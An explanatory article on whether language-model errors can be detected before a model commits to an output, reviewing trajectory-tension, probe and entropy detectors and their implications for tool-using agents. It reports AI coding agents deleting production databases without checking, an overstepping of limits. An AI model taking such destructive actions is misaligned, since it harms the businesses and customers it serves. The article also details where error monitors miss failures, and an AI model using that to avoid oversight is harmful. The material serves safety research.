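# Can a language model's errors be detected before it commits to an output, and what follows for agents that use tools

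## What an error, a warning signal and a commitment are

A language model reads a passage and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Other software picks a piece, appends it and runs the model again. An agent is a language model that can also call tools. To call one, it writes text in a fixed format that names a function and its arguments, and the surrounding software runs that function. Often the function only looks something up, but it may also pay an invoice or empty a database table. A wrong word in the text then causes a change outside the text that somebody has to repair.

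Research on error detection looks for a sign that a model is producing the wrong word, early enough to prevent the consequences. This matters in practice because safeguards around agents depend on the assumption that errors become visible while someone can still step in, as *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026) argues. Whether errors do become visible in time depends a good deal on what counts as an error and what the sign must precede, and papers in this field use the same words for different things.

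One example can carry most of the distinctions. A company keeps two databases, one for tests and one, the production database, with live customer data. An agent has the instruction to delete old test records, and it writes:

`delete_records(database="production", older_than="2025-01-01")`

The format is valid and the date is sensible. One word is wrong.

### How the wrong word gets written

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. For every token, each of the model's few dozen successive layers computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Llama3-8B, an open model used in several of the experiments, has 8 billion adjustable parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Each layer adds corrections to the hidden state from the layer below, some of them computed from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts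 the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Anything that makes "production" more likely than "test" must act through the hidden states, so researchers look there for signs of errors.

Researchers usually study hidden states with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from a hidden state. Most probes multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum to a value between 0 and 1. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher collects many of the model's answers, marks each as right or wrong, stores a hidden state for each and fits the weights. If the probe then does well on new answers, the hidden states contain information related to correctness in a form that a simple classifier can read. This doesn't show that the model uses that information when it picks its words.

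Whether an error appears also depends on how the software picks the next token. Suppose that after `database="` the model gives 98% to "production" and 2% to "test". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt leads to the same bad call every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about two runs in a hundred would name the test database. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.7 raises the 98% to 99.6%, and a value close to 0 makes sampling behave like greedy decoding. A detector that works under one setting may fail under another, as happened to the one Ruddell tested. Sampling thirty answers to the same question also shows how stable the answer is, which a single greedy answer cannot show.

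### Four moments in one delete call

Suppose the agent writes a few lines of reasoning before the call. Its choice of database may be fixed partway through those lines, before either name has appeared. Settling is the point after which the model's eventual answer no longer changes. Many papers call it commitment.

Finding it takes some care. One could stop the model halfway, let it finish by greedy decoding and check whether the answer comes out the same. It always does, because greedy decoding from a point on a greedy path just retraces the rest of that path, so this test would place settling at the very first token of every response. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoided the trap by working with probabilities. At each point in the response they computed how likely the model would be to continue at once with either of two answers, adding up the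 agreed wordings of each, and took the difference of the logarithms. For the delete call that would be

δ = ln P(production) − ln P(test)

A δ of zero means an even split, and the sign shows which answer is ahead. Settling is the first point at which the eventual answer leads by at least 2 (roughly 88% against 12%) and never loses the lead before the answer appears. This point can be identified only in hindsight, because confirming that the lead lasted requires the rest of the response up to the answer.

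Emission is the writing of the tokens that state the answer or the tool call. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a small program marked the first token at which it could read off an answer, and the model settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens earlier, depending on the version of the task. The experiments used one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with greedy decoding, on toy tasks such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even, with a fixed layout and the verdict on the last line. They show that settling can precede emission, but not how large the gap would be in an agent at work. An agent that writes its call straight away, with no reasoning first, may have settled before its first token.

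Execution happens when the surrounding software runs the call. The model does not determine how long after emission this happens. The software can run the call within milliseconds or hold it overnight until a person approves it.

The fourth moment is the one after which nobody can undo the effect, and how long it comes after execution can depend on which interface the agent uses. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS with a single call to the firm's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and some of its customers could not find the bookings of people who had come to collect a car. The call carried a valid access token, so Railway's programming interface ran the deletion at once, as it would have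 done for any script. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab of Railway, explains that the same deletion through Railway's dashboard would have waited 48 hours, with an option to undo it.

Even the immediate deletion was not final, because Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters. It restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). More than 30 hours after the deletion, though, Railway had still not told the founder of PocketOS whether recovery was possible. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to its programming interface. A similar accident three months later seems to have ended worse. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment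 for a test one and destroyed the database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

"Before commitment" can therefore mean at least four things, which call for different safeguards. Before the model settles on a database, a warning has to come from inside the model or from its partial reasoning, and in principle it could still steer the model to the other database. After the model settles but before it emits the name, a warning can come from the same sources, but it has to trigger a halt or a forced correction, because otherwise the model will write "production". Once the name is in the output, a ten-line program with a list of protected databases can catch it without access to hidden states. After the command runs, only an undo or a backup helps.

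The warning margin, which Ruddell proposed, is the number of tokens between the first warning signal and the point at which the model settles on an output. If the margin is zero, the signal comes too late to help before the model settles. There may still be time to act on it between emission and execution, and whoever builds the software decides how long that period lasts.

### Four ways to be wrong

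The word "production" can get into the call by several routes, and they differ in whether anything inside the model could register a problem.

The agent may lack a fact. Suppose the databases are named `db-4` and `db-7`, and neither the prompt nor the model's training indicates which one is live. The model fills the gap with whatever seems likely. The PocketOS deletion looks like a case of this. In the agent's own account, quoted in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a staging volume (storage for a rehearsal copy of the system) and had not checked. That account deserves some caution, because the model generated it afterwards, in the same way as any other text, and nobody has compared it with the computation that produced the call.

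A model can also have all the facts it needs and still reason incorrectly. For example, a table in the prompt lists both databases with their roles, and the model takes the name from the wrong row.

An error can also come from the instructions. A prompt might include a rule that every database, including the production one, counts as a test database for this job. The model then writes the call, even though it learned in training to associate "production" firmly with live data. In the main example of Ruddell's paper, a prompt with an odd rule for counting steps leads models to answer 48 when the right answer is 36. People could disagree about whose error this is, since the model followed its instructions.

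Last, a model can reason soundly from false context. Suppose an outdated configuration file labels the production server "test". The model reads the file correctly, concludes that the server is a test server, and issues the same command that a careful engineer with only that file would have issued.

A conflict signal is a measurable disturbance in the hidden states when something pushes a model towards an answer at odds with what it has learned. It requires two things that conflict. The imposed rule is the clearest candidate, because the rule conflicts with the model's training. The missing fact involves no such conflict, because the model has learned nothing that contradicts its guess. A slip in reasoning is harder to classify. The correct row of the table is in the context and may leave a trace in the hidden states alongside the wrong row, in which case two parts of the computation would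 disagree. But it may equally leave no usable trace.

False context divides into two cases, for which there is direct evidence. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) had Llama3-8B answer factual questions from memory, then gave it the same questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted the remembered answer. They trained probes on the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, before the first word of the answer, to tell the two situations apart. The probes did no better than chance in the earliest layers, improved from about the 8th layer, and reached roughly 90% accuracy around the 14th. A fuller follow-up study, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), describes the same rise towards the middle layers. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in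 Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) applied probes token by token to models that take in images as well as text, and found the strongest conflict signals at layer 20 of a 7-billion-parameter model and layer 39 of an 11-billion-parameter one.

Probes can therefore detect planted contradictions in small open models, but this is of limited use to an agent. The probe detects a disagreement between the passage and the model's memory, and either could be wrong. It would also respond to a current document that corrects an outdated memory, in which case the model should follow the document. Zhao and colleagues could predict which source the model would follow, using layers slightly later than those where the conflict was clearest, but that prediction doesn't show which source is right.

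The other limit is that a conflict signal requires the model to have learned something that contradicts the text. It has when a passage names the wrong capital of France, but not when a stale file lists a company's server names, because no training text mentioned those servers. Much of what an agent acts on is similarly private and recent, so the false configuration file seems unlikely to produce a conflict signal, at least of the kind these experiments measured.

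### Spread-out probability and the confident mistake

The other family of warnings measures hesitation, in a purely statistical sense. An uncertainty signal is any measure of how far the model's probability is spread over different answers. The standard one is entropy. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. If the model gives 50% to each database, each term contributes 0.5 × 1, and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. At 98% against 2% the first term is 0.98 × 0.029, or 0.03, and the second is 0.02 × 5.64, or 0.11, which makes 0.14 bits. A monitor that holds back any call above half a bit would stop the first agent and let the second through.

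Suppose the second agent puts 98% on "test" in one run, where the call is correct, and 98% on "production" in another, where it is wrong. The entropy is 0.14 bits in both runs because it depends only on the probabilities, not on which answer is correct. δ is −3.9 in the first run and +3.9 in the second, equally far from the even split. Zhang and colleagues observed this in practice. Their measure followed whatever answer the model eventually gave, and it settled on wrong answers too.

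High entropy does not always indicate an error. If a model splits its probability between "production" and "prod", two names for the same server, entropy measured over single tokens will be high even though both names lead to the same outcome. Avoiding this requires grouping wordings by meaning before measuring entropy, which takes substantial work for free-form text.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) sorted a model's errors on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set, by drawing 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. On some questions the model gave more than ten different answers. On others, a right and a wrong answer appeared at similar rates. On still others, the model gave the same wrong answer in at least half of the draws, sometimes without ever giving the right one. The entropy of the answers would be high when they are scattered, about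 1 bit when they are split evenly between two, and zero when all 30 are the same, whether that answer is right or wrong.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors that recur identically across samples become no rarer as models grow, and in some cases become more frequent. The four common detection methods it tested all had clear weaknesses on these errors, probably because a method that looks for disagreement among samples can't detect an error that every sample repeats.

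The two families of signal can therefore give different results for the same call. A model that follows an imposed rule may assign 98% probability to the answer the rule requires, with low entropy, while its hidden states show a disturbance. A model that lacks a fact may split its probability evenly between answers without showing any conflict. The error from the stale configuration file is harder to detect because it can easily produce neither signal.

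### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each output a suspicion score. Papers mostly summarise a detector's quality by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

Suppose three wrong answers have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right ones have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives nine pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three right answers' scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in 7 of the 9 pairs, a fraction of 0.78.

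Orgad and colleagues used this measure to score probes that identified the type of error from hidden states, across four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 on questions with many scattered answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 on consistent, confident mistakes and hardly better on questions with two competing answers. They separated one type from all other cases, including correct answers, so the scores don't measure how well they would separate wrong answers from right ones. Still, confident mistakes were also the hardest type to recognise from hidden states, although the scores were above chance.

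A working monitor needs a threshold above which it holds a call back, and the AUROC leaves that choice open. Three more measures describe what happens once somebody has made it. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are really wrong. Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. For the six answers above:

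| Threshold | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

A silent error is a wrong output for which the detector in use gives no warning. At a threshold of 0.5, the wrong answer with a score of 0.4 is a silent error. At 0.35, the detector flags the same answer, so the error is no longer silent. The term therefore means little unless the detector and its setting are also named.

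Half of those six answers were wrong, but a deployed agent should make errors much less often. Suppose it writes 900 correct calls and 30 wrong ones, and the detector's threshold (0.5), recall and false alarm rate stay the same. The detector catches 20 of the wrong calls but also stops 300 correct ones. The AUROC is still 0.78, but precision has dropped from 67% to about 6%, so fifteen out of sixteen flagged calls are correct.

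## A conflict signal found in one small model

A detector that reacted only when something pushed the model into a mistake, and early enough to stop it, would help whoever runs the agent far more than one that holds back fifteen correct calls for every wrong one. In March 2026 Ruddell reported a signal that looked like this in Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The signal came 57 tokens before the model settled on a wrong answer. A month later, in *Structural Rigidity and the 57-Token Predictive Window* (2026), Ruddell published the formula behind the signal and tried it on larger models. So far the signal has appeared in one model, run in one particular way, and the experiments can't show whether it responds to errors or to strange instructions.

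### A ratio of two lengths

At any one layer, the hidden state changes from token to token as the model reads and writes. One can picture the changes as a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. The velocity v is the step from one hidden state to the next, and the acceleration a is the difference between that step and the one before it. Trajectory tension is the size of the acceleration divided by the size of the velocity:

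ϱ = ‖a‖ / ‖v‖

The double bars mean length, the square root of the sum of the squared components. Two dimensions are enough to see how the ratio behaves. In these three examples, v is the later of the two steps.

| Path | First step | Second step | Acceleration | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1.41 |
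| (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1.01, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.01, 0) | (−0.99, 0) | 99 |

The straight path has no tension, and the right-angled turn has a tension of √2. The last path is also straight, but it has a tension of 99 solely because its second step is one hundredth the length of its first.

Ruddell describes tension as a measure of how sharply the direction of movement changes. If v is the later of the two steps, a change of direction alone can't explain large values, because tension can't exceed 1 plus the length of the earlier step divided by the length of the later one. When the steps are equally long, that limit is 2, which a complete about-turn reaches. Tension in Phi-3-mini reached 156 in one experiment, so some step must have been at least 155 times shorter than the step before it. If v is instead the average of the two steps, a near about-turn can also produce a very large value, because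 the steps almost cancel. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) defines a close relative of tension, with the velocity squared, and notes that it grows large when the step is small.

The April paper does not specify the convention, or whether the differences are between tokens within a layer, as described above, or between layers within a token. A difference between tokens mixes any disturbance with the ordinary change from one word to the next, whereas a difference between layers is the correction that a single layer makes.

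### One puzzle, two prompts

The 57 tokens come from a single puzzle: take 8, double it, subtract 4, and multiply the result by the number of steps taken so far. Ruddell counts starting with 8 as a step, which makes three steps and an answer of 12 × 3 = 36. (Counting only the doubling and the subtraction gives 24.) He gave the models this puzzle with one of two prompts. One guided them to 36. The other defined a step as any action, including reading the problem, numbered the steps on that basis and gave the count as 4. A model that uses that count answers 12 × 4 = 48.

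With the guiding prompt and greedy decoding, Phi-3-mini answered 36, and the detector found no spike in its tension score of 1,582. With the misleading prompt it answered 48, and the score rose to 2,806. The spike began at token 37 and the model settled at token 94, so the warning margin was 57 tokens, which take one to two seconds to generate on a consumer graphics card. Mistral-7B-Instruct, about twice the size, also answered 48. It settled at token 10, with a score of 739 and no spike.

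Ruddell calls Mistral's behaviour silent commitment failure, meaning that the model settles on a wrong output and writes it without any signal that would have let a monitor or a person step in first. But the experiment measured only one signal, so a different detector might have caught Mistral's 48, which the tension detector missed.

The paper's main result is that two of the three models it could evaluate failed silently. The other silent model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for which Ruddell reports a margin of zero and no tension values. He reports no correct run for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the 739 can't be compared with anything. Three more models could not be evaluated because they could not follow the test's format. All three were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

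How he located the settling point is also unclear. The March paper distinguishes commitment, when the output becomes determined, from collapse, when no intervention can change it, but uses both words for the end of the margin. The procedure is available only on request. If token 94 is just where the answer appears in the text, the model may have settled much earlier. A gap like the 17 to 31 tokens that Zhang and colleagues measured would make the 57-token margin much shorter.

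To see how stable the pattern was, Ruddell also sampled 50 runs of Phi-3-mini with the misleading prompt at a temperature of 0.7. The detector found a spike in 17 of them, on average at token 49. The model settled in 48 runs, on average at token 96, and in 31 of those no spike came first. When there was a spike, it came an average of 58 tokens before the model settled, with a standard deviation of 19, which was much the same lead as before.

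Ruddell does not report what the model answered in the sampled runs, so these figures don't show how many errors the detector missed. At a temperature of 0.7, the model may sometimes have answered 36 despite the odd definition. The detector caught about a third of the errors if all 48 runs ended in the wrong answer, but it did very well if most of the 31 runs it did not flag ended in 36.

He also sampled 50 Mistral runs and found no spike in any. These runs used the base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, which he says could not follow the protocol reliably and which settled in only 23 of the 50 runs. He acknowledges the mismatch, which leaves one greedy run as the only evidence that the instruction-tuned Mistral produces no spike.

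### What the spike may be responding to

The result in Phi-3-mini probably reflects a real difference in how the model processes the two prompts, not noise. On another problem, described below, the misleading prompt raised tension 67-fold. Ruddell obtained about the same ratio on a laptop and on a data-centre machine, with different versions of the software. The effect is concentrated in layers 13 to 19 and fades to almost nothing by the last layer.

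The high tension may come from the peculiar instructions rather than the error. The model answered 48 because the prompt defined a step in a way that makes the count 4, and 48 is arguably the right answer to the question as posed. The runs with high tension had both a wrong answer and peculiar instructions, while the runs with low tension had neither. A prompt with an equally peculiar definition that still leads to 36 would separate the two explanations. If tension rose there too, the detector would be picking up odd prompts. Neither paper includes such a control.

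The other obvious test would be on spontaneous errors, and the March paper reports many. Ruddell gave Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4b short problems in twelve areas of reasoning, and all three models failed in five of them. Told that John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than John, all three answered that John is taller. All three also answered that cutting a rope into three pieces takes three minutes at one minute a cut, though it takes only two cuts. These mistakes are closer to an agent's everyday errors because no one induced them.

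He reports no tension values for these answers, and the test recorded only that they were wrong. But later in the paper he cites the failures on contradictions as silent, and concludes that no monitor would notice an agent that applied contradictory firewall rules. One of the three models was Phi-3-mini, which does have the signal, and its tension may have spiked when it answered "John".

The March paper also doesn't provide enough data to estimate a false alarm rate. It contains one greedy run of the puzzle in which Phi-3-mini answered correctly, and that run had no spike. If spikes appeared in 34% of both wrong and correct outputs, the detector would be no better than chance, yet every number published for the sampled runs would be the same. Ruddell set the threshold at four times the baseline to favour precision over recall, and left the analysis of other thresholds for later. Without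 more correct runs, we can't tell whether this threshold achieved any precision.

### Errors that one can see and errors that one can fix

A warning is useful only if the answer can still be changed, so Ruddell measured correction separately. Before a response was complete, he inserted a required format, an instruction to verify the answer, or a reminder of the contradiction. He then checked whether the model complied and whether its answer was correct. Mistral-7B-Instruct passed the compliance test for three of the five formats, and Phi-3-mini passed for two. The best correction rate for each was 100%, counting only trials in which the model followed the format. This restriction matters because GPT-2-Medium, a base model with 355 million parameters, also reached 100% but passed the compliance test for none of the five formats.

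He combines the two measurements into a governability matrix. Governability is his term for how well a model's errors can be detected before it commits to an output and corrected once detected.

| | Correctable | Not correctable |
|---|---|---|
| **Detectable** | Governable: Phi-3-mini | Monitor only: no model |
| **Not detectable** | Steer blind: Mistral-7B-Instruct | Ungovernable: no model |

Llama-3.2-3B is missing from the table because he did not finish its correction tests. "Steer blind" means that a correction would work but nothing indicates when to apply it. He gives deployment advice for each cell. He intends the classification to apply to a model on a particular kind of task, since a model might be governable in arithmetic but not elsewhere.

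The distinction between seeing an error and being able to fix it is sound, and it doesn't depend on tension, since any detector could be used to sort models into the rows. But the matrix includes only two models, which leaves two of its four cells empty. The rows also reduce a rate to a yes or no. Phi-3-mini counts as detectable because of its greedy run, but Ruddell downgrades it to "conditionally governable" for sampling, where spikes occurred in 34% of runs.

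According to the March abstract, the same supportive prompts improved one model, left another unchanged and made a third worse. But the paper's results table lists one improvement and two models with no change. Ruddell judged the improvement, in Phi-3-mini, qualitatively because his test software had not recorded the accuracy.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning

According to the March paper, pretraining (the long initial training on large amounts of text) permanently determines whether a model has the signal, and light fine-tuning can neither create nor remove it. If so, operators who want to use the signal would have to choose a model that already has it.

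The evidence comes from an experiment that used two prompts for the calculation 2 + 3 × 6. One guides the model to the right answer, 20. The other includes an instruction to add first, which gives 30. Ruddell compared Phi-3-mini with the Mistral base model and two copies of that base model lightly fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. One copy was fine-tuned on general conversations and the other on mathematics problems.

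| Model | Tension, led to 20 | Tension, led to 30 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 2.31 | 156.54 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B base | 111.34 | 144.42 | 1.30 |
| Mistral-7B base, fine-tuned on conversations | 2.26 | 2.22 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B base, fine-tuned on mathematics | 105.38 | 113.98 | 1.08 |

Phi-3-mini's ratio is 52 times Mistral's (67.7 / 1.30), while fine-tuning moved Mistral's ratio by at most 0.32. Ruddell presents this as a two-by-two experiment that crosses two architectures with two kinds of training, but the table doesn't include a fine-tuned version of Phi-3-mini, the only model that showed the signal. The claim that fine-tuning can't remove the signal is therefore untested. Two light fine-tunes of one base model give some support to the claim that fine-tuning can't create it.

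The third row is also hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining fixes a model's internal geometry. Fine-tuning on conversations cut Mistral's tension by a factor of 49 when it was heading to the right answer (111.34 / 2.26) and 65 when it was heading to the wrong one (144.42 / 2.22). The ratio between the two changed little because both fell. But a monitor would read the tension itself, and with a threshold of 50 it would raise an alarm on every run of the base model, right or wrong, and on no run of the fine-tuned copy. Before fine-tuning, Mistral's tension on a correct answer was much closer to Phi-3-mini's on a wrong answer than on a correct one.

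Ruddell's two papers also give inconsistent accounts of where the signal comes from. In the March paper he attributes it to pretraining, but a few pages later he credits fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning. A table in the April paper lists the origin as post-training, which means everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (training based on people's ratings of answers). The same table describes the signal as one that can be switched on and off, yet elsewhere in the paper he repeats that it is fixed during pretraining. He had conceded in March that Phi-3 and Mistral differ in data, supervision and architecture, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. That concession seems right, and it leaves the signal's origin open.

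### The chat template switches it off

For the April paper, Ruddell extended the search to models of up to 72 billion parameters and tested prompts with and without a chat template. Instruction-tuned models learn from conversations in a fixed layout, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A chat template adds these markers to a prompt. Without the template, the model receives the bare text and continues it.

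He timed the signal on the step puzzle. For the other measurement, he added up tension over all layers on the order-of-operations sum and divided the misled run's total by the correct run's.

| Model | Chat template | First signal on the step puzzle | Ratio of total tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | off | 57 tokens before settling | 19.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | on | none | 1.04 |
| Phi-3-medium (14 billion) | on | 1 token after settling | no valid result |
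| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (32 billion) | on | none | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | off | none | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3 | on | none | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | off | 24 tokens after settling | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | on | none | 1.04 |

Only the top row has an early signal. The next row matters more for agents, because chat assistants and tool-using agents normally run with the template on. The template doesn't change the model's parameters, and Ruddell reports identical final outputs with and without it, but the ratio fell from 19.5 to 1.04 with it on. No early signal appeared in any of the five models with the template on.

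He concludes that a safety assessment must name the exact configuration as well as the model, and this conclusion does not depend on one's view of tension. It is less clear why the template has this effect. On the step puzzle, Phi-3-mini settled at token 92 with the template off (in the April measurements) and at token 4 with it on. The text leading to the answer was therefore almost certainly different, so "identical final outputs" must mean identical final answers. A margin of 57 tokens is also impossible with the template on, because the model settles at token 4.

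Length could affect the size of the tension as well as the margin. The 156.54 in the March table is the highest tension during the response, and a longer response has more chances to reach a high value. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found that failing to account for length reversed a result. They followed hidden states at fixed layers while models worked on 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, and measured how direct each path was by dividing the distance from its start to its end by the distance travelled. After they removed the effect of length, harder problems had more direct paths in all three subjects. Before that correction, harder problems seemed to have less direct paths, because they also have longer answers and longer paths are arithmetically less direct.

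They did not study tension, so we can only guess how far the lesson applies to it. Ruddell does not give the lengths of the matched responses or correct for them. He accepts that a long response is necessary for the signal but argues that it isn't sufficient, because Llama-3.3 showed no signal in 256-token responses even though it did not settle until token 171. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the fall from 19.5 to 1.04 comes from shorter responses. One could test this with little effort by making Phi-3-mini write out its reasoning with the template on and measuring tension again.

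The template result undermines another of Ruddell's arguments. He tried six kinds of misleading prompt on each model, all with the sum 2 + 3 × 6. Phi-3-mini was misled by two of them with the template off and three with it on, while the other models were misled by five or six. Phi-3-mini was also the only model whose error was detectable, and Ruddell suspects that its resistance to misleading prompts and the detectable signal have a common cause. But with the template on, the signal disappears even though Phi-3-mini is still the hardest model to mislead.

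### A pattern that runs backwards, and one that never moves

Llama-3.3 without its template had a ratio of 0.85, so tension was higher on the way to the right answer. In the middle layers, from the 38th to the 43rd, the ratio fell to 0.68. The April abstract compares this 0.68 with Phi-3-mini's 19.5, but 19.5 covers all layers. The equivalent comparisons are 0.85 with 19.5 over the whole model, or 0.68 with 55.3 over each model's most striking layers. Ruddell infers that training has made wrong answers the easier path for Llama. However, each ratio comes from one pair of runs, and he has not measured how much it varies between repetitions, so 0.85 may be a real reversal or just normal scatter around 1.

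Qwen2.5's ratios in the 47th to 52nd layers agree to four decimal places with the template on and off, and so do its published total tensions. Ruddell interprets this as geometry fixed by pretraining. But the template adds tokens to the input, and later tokens draw on earlier ones, so every hidden state after the added tokens should change at least a little. The exact agreement suggests that both measurements may have used the same input, which someone with the code could check in minutes.

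A working monitor couldn't compute this ratio, even where it is large. Ruddell obtained 19.5 by running the same problem twice, once towards the right answer and once towards the wrong one, and dividing one result by the other. An agent in the middle of a job has only one run, and if it also had a run known to be correct, it wouldn't need the monitor. The spike detector may avoid this problem, since its baseline could come from the early tokens of the same response, but Ruddell does not say how he obtained his baseline.

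The April paper itself confuses the ratio with the raw tension. Its sample code adds up the tension values of a response and blocks the response if the total exceeds 5. Elsewhere, the paper proposes 5 as a minimum for the ratio, and describes that figure as illustrative and not statistically validated. In the paper's measurements, the tension totals for correct runs lie between 65.5 and 192.4. The code would block every run in the experiment, including all the correct ones.

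### No signal in 72 trials with facts

If tension arises because an imposed rule contradicts something the model has learned, it should stay low when a model makes up a fact. To test this, Ruddell asked the models nine questions. Three were about obscure details, such as the last note that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann left. Three had a false premise, for example that Hemingway won a Pulitzer Prize in 1954, when he won it in 1953. The other three were about things that the models could not know or that did not exist, such as the crew of a Mars mission in 2025. He tested all nine questions in each of the eight configurations in the table above and found no predictive signal in any of the 72 trials.

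Tension reached 142 in Phi-3-mini, close to the 156 recorded before the wrong sum, and 349 in Phi-3-medium. The detector did not flag these values because a spike must last for three tokens in a row to count.

Ruddell concludes that no measurement of a model's internal geometry can detect made-up facts. He explains this with an analogy to Hopfield networks, a 1982 model of memory in which a network settles into stable states, some of which match nothing it has stored. A language model that invents a fact would similarly settle into a stable but false state, with no stored truth to pull it elsewhere. He says he has not derived this from the mathematics of language models.

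The trials can't support that conclusion, mainly because Ruddell did not systematically record the models' answers. If a model replied that no crew flew to Mars in 2025, it made no mistake, and the lack of a signal was correct. Some models may have objected to the false premises. Phi-3-mini without its template settled at token 86 on the question about Einstein failing mathematics, compared with tokens 2 to 26 on the other questions with false premises. Ruddell notes that it may have been explaining that the story is a myth.

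Most of the 72 trials with facts were also uninformative. Seven of the eight configurations had given no early signal even on the step puzzle, where the error was certain and the provocation strong, so the lack of a signal in their 63 trials with facts adds little. The other nine trials used Phi-3-mini without its template. A detector that catches a quarter of factual errors would still give no signal in any of the nine about 8% of the time (0.75⁹ = 0.075) if all nine answers were wrong, and more often if some were right.

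The questions with false premises are an awkward test of the explanation in any case. Einstein's school record and Newton's apple are familiar myths, and the training data must contain many corrections of them. A model that accepted such a premise would be contradicting something it had learned, just as with the odd definition of a step. By Ruddell's account, its tension should then have risen, and it would count against the account if it did not. Nobody can tell whether this happened without seeing the model's answers.

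"Any instrument" is also too broad. Tension reduces thousands of numbers to one, but classifiers trained on the full hidden state can detect signs of factual errors. Ruddell himself cites work by Ghasemabadi and Niu that predicts correctness from a model's internal states as it writes. The zero-in-72 result therefore applies only to tension at one threshold.

### Similar measures on ordinary errors

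Damirchi and colleagues studied the same kind of path without pushing models into mistakes. They computed velocity, acceleration and two forms of curvature from layer to layer in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They gave each model questions from standard benchmarks, each with a right or a wrong answer, and tested whether the measures could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Most measures did somewhat better than chance. Velocity did best, and on some datasets it was more accurate than the Llama model's own choice of answer, but no measure did well consistently across datasets. The results were less consistent on Qwen2.5-14B, where no measure came near the accuracy of the model's own choices.

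This study did not replicate Ruddell's work. Its answers came from the benchmark, so there was no settling point to predict, and it did not measure tension exactly as Ruddell did. The results do suggest that the shape of the path carries some information about ordinary errors, and that a fixed rule such as "high means wrong" extracts it poorly. Damirchi and colleagues then trained a classifier on the steps themselves, including their directions, and it generalized better to new datasets than simple probes did.

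The direction of the effect may also differ between models. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) compares correct and incorrect runs of a reasoning model, one trained to write out long chains of thought before answering. Hidden states tended to change more on the correct runs, most clearly near the end of the response. The two kinds of run hardly differed in a comparison model without that training. Step size is the denominator of tension, so this finding doesn't translate directly into higher or lower tension. But the finding makes it harder to treat instability in the hidden states as a general symptom of error, and so does Llama's reversed ratio, if it is real.

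### Whether anyone can check it

Ruddell lists many of the limits himself. Every measurement in the April paper is a single greedy run without a confidence interval. The positive result depends on one version of one model. All models except Phi-3-medium ran with their parameters compressed to 4 bits each, and they may behave differently at full precision. The tests cover arithmetic, and he says it is entirely unknown whether any of the results carry over to planning or writing code, which is most of what agents do. He is much more careful in these caveats than in his abstracts or in the March paper's conclusion that organisations rely on security systems whose basic assumption fails for most of the models he tested.

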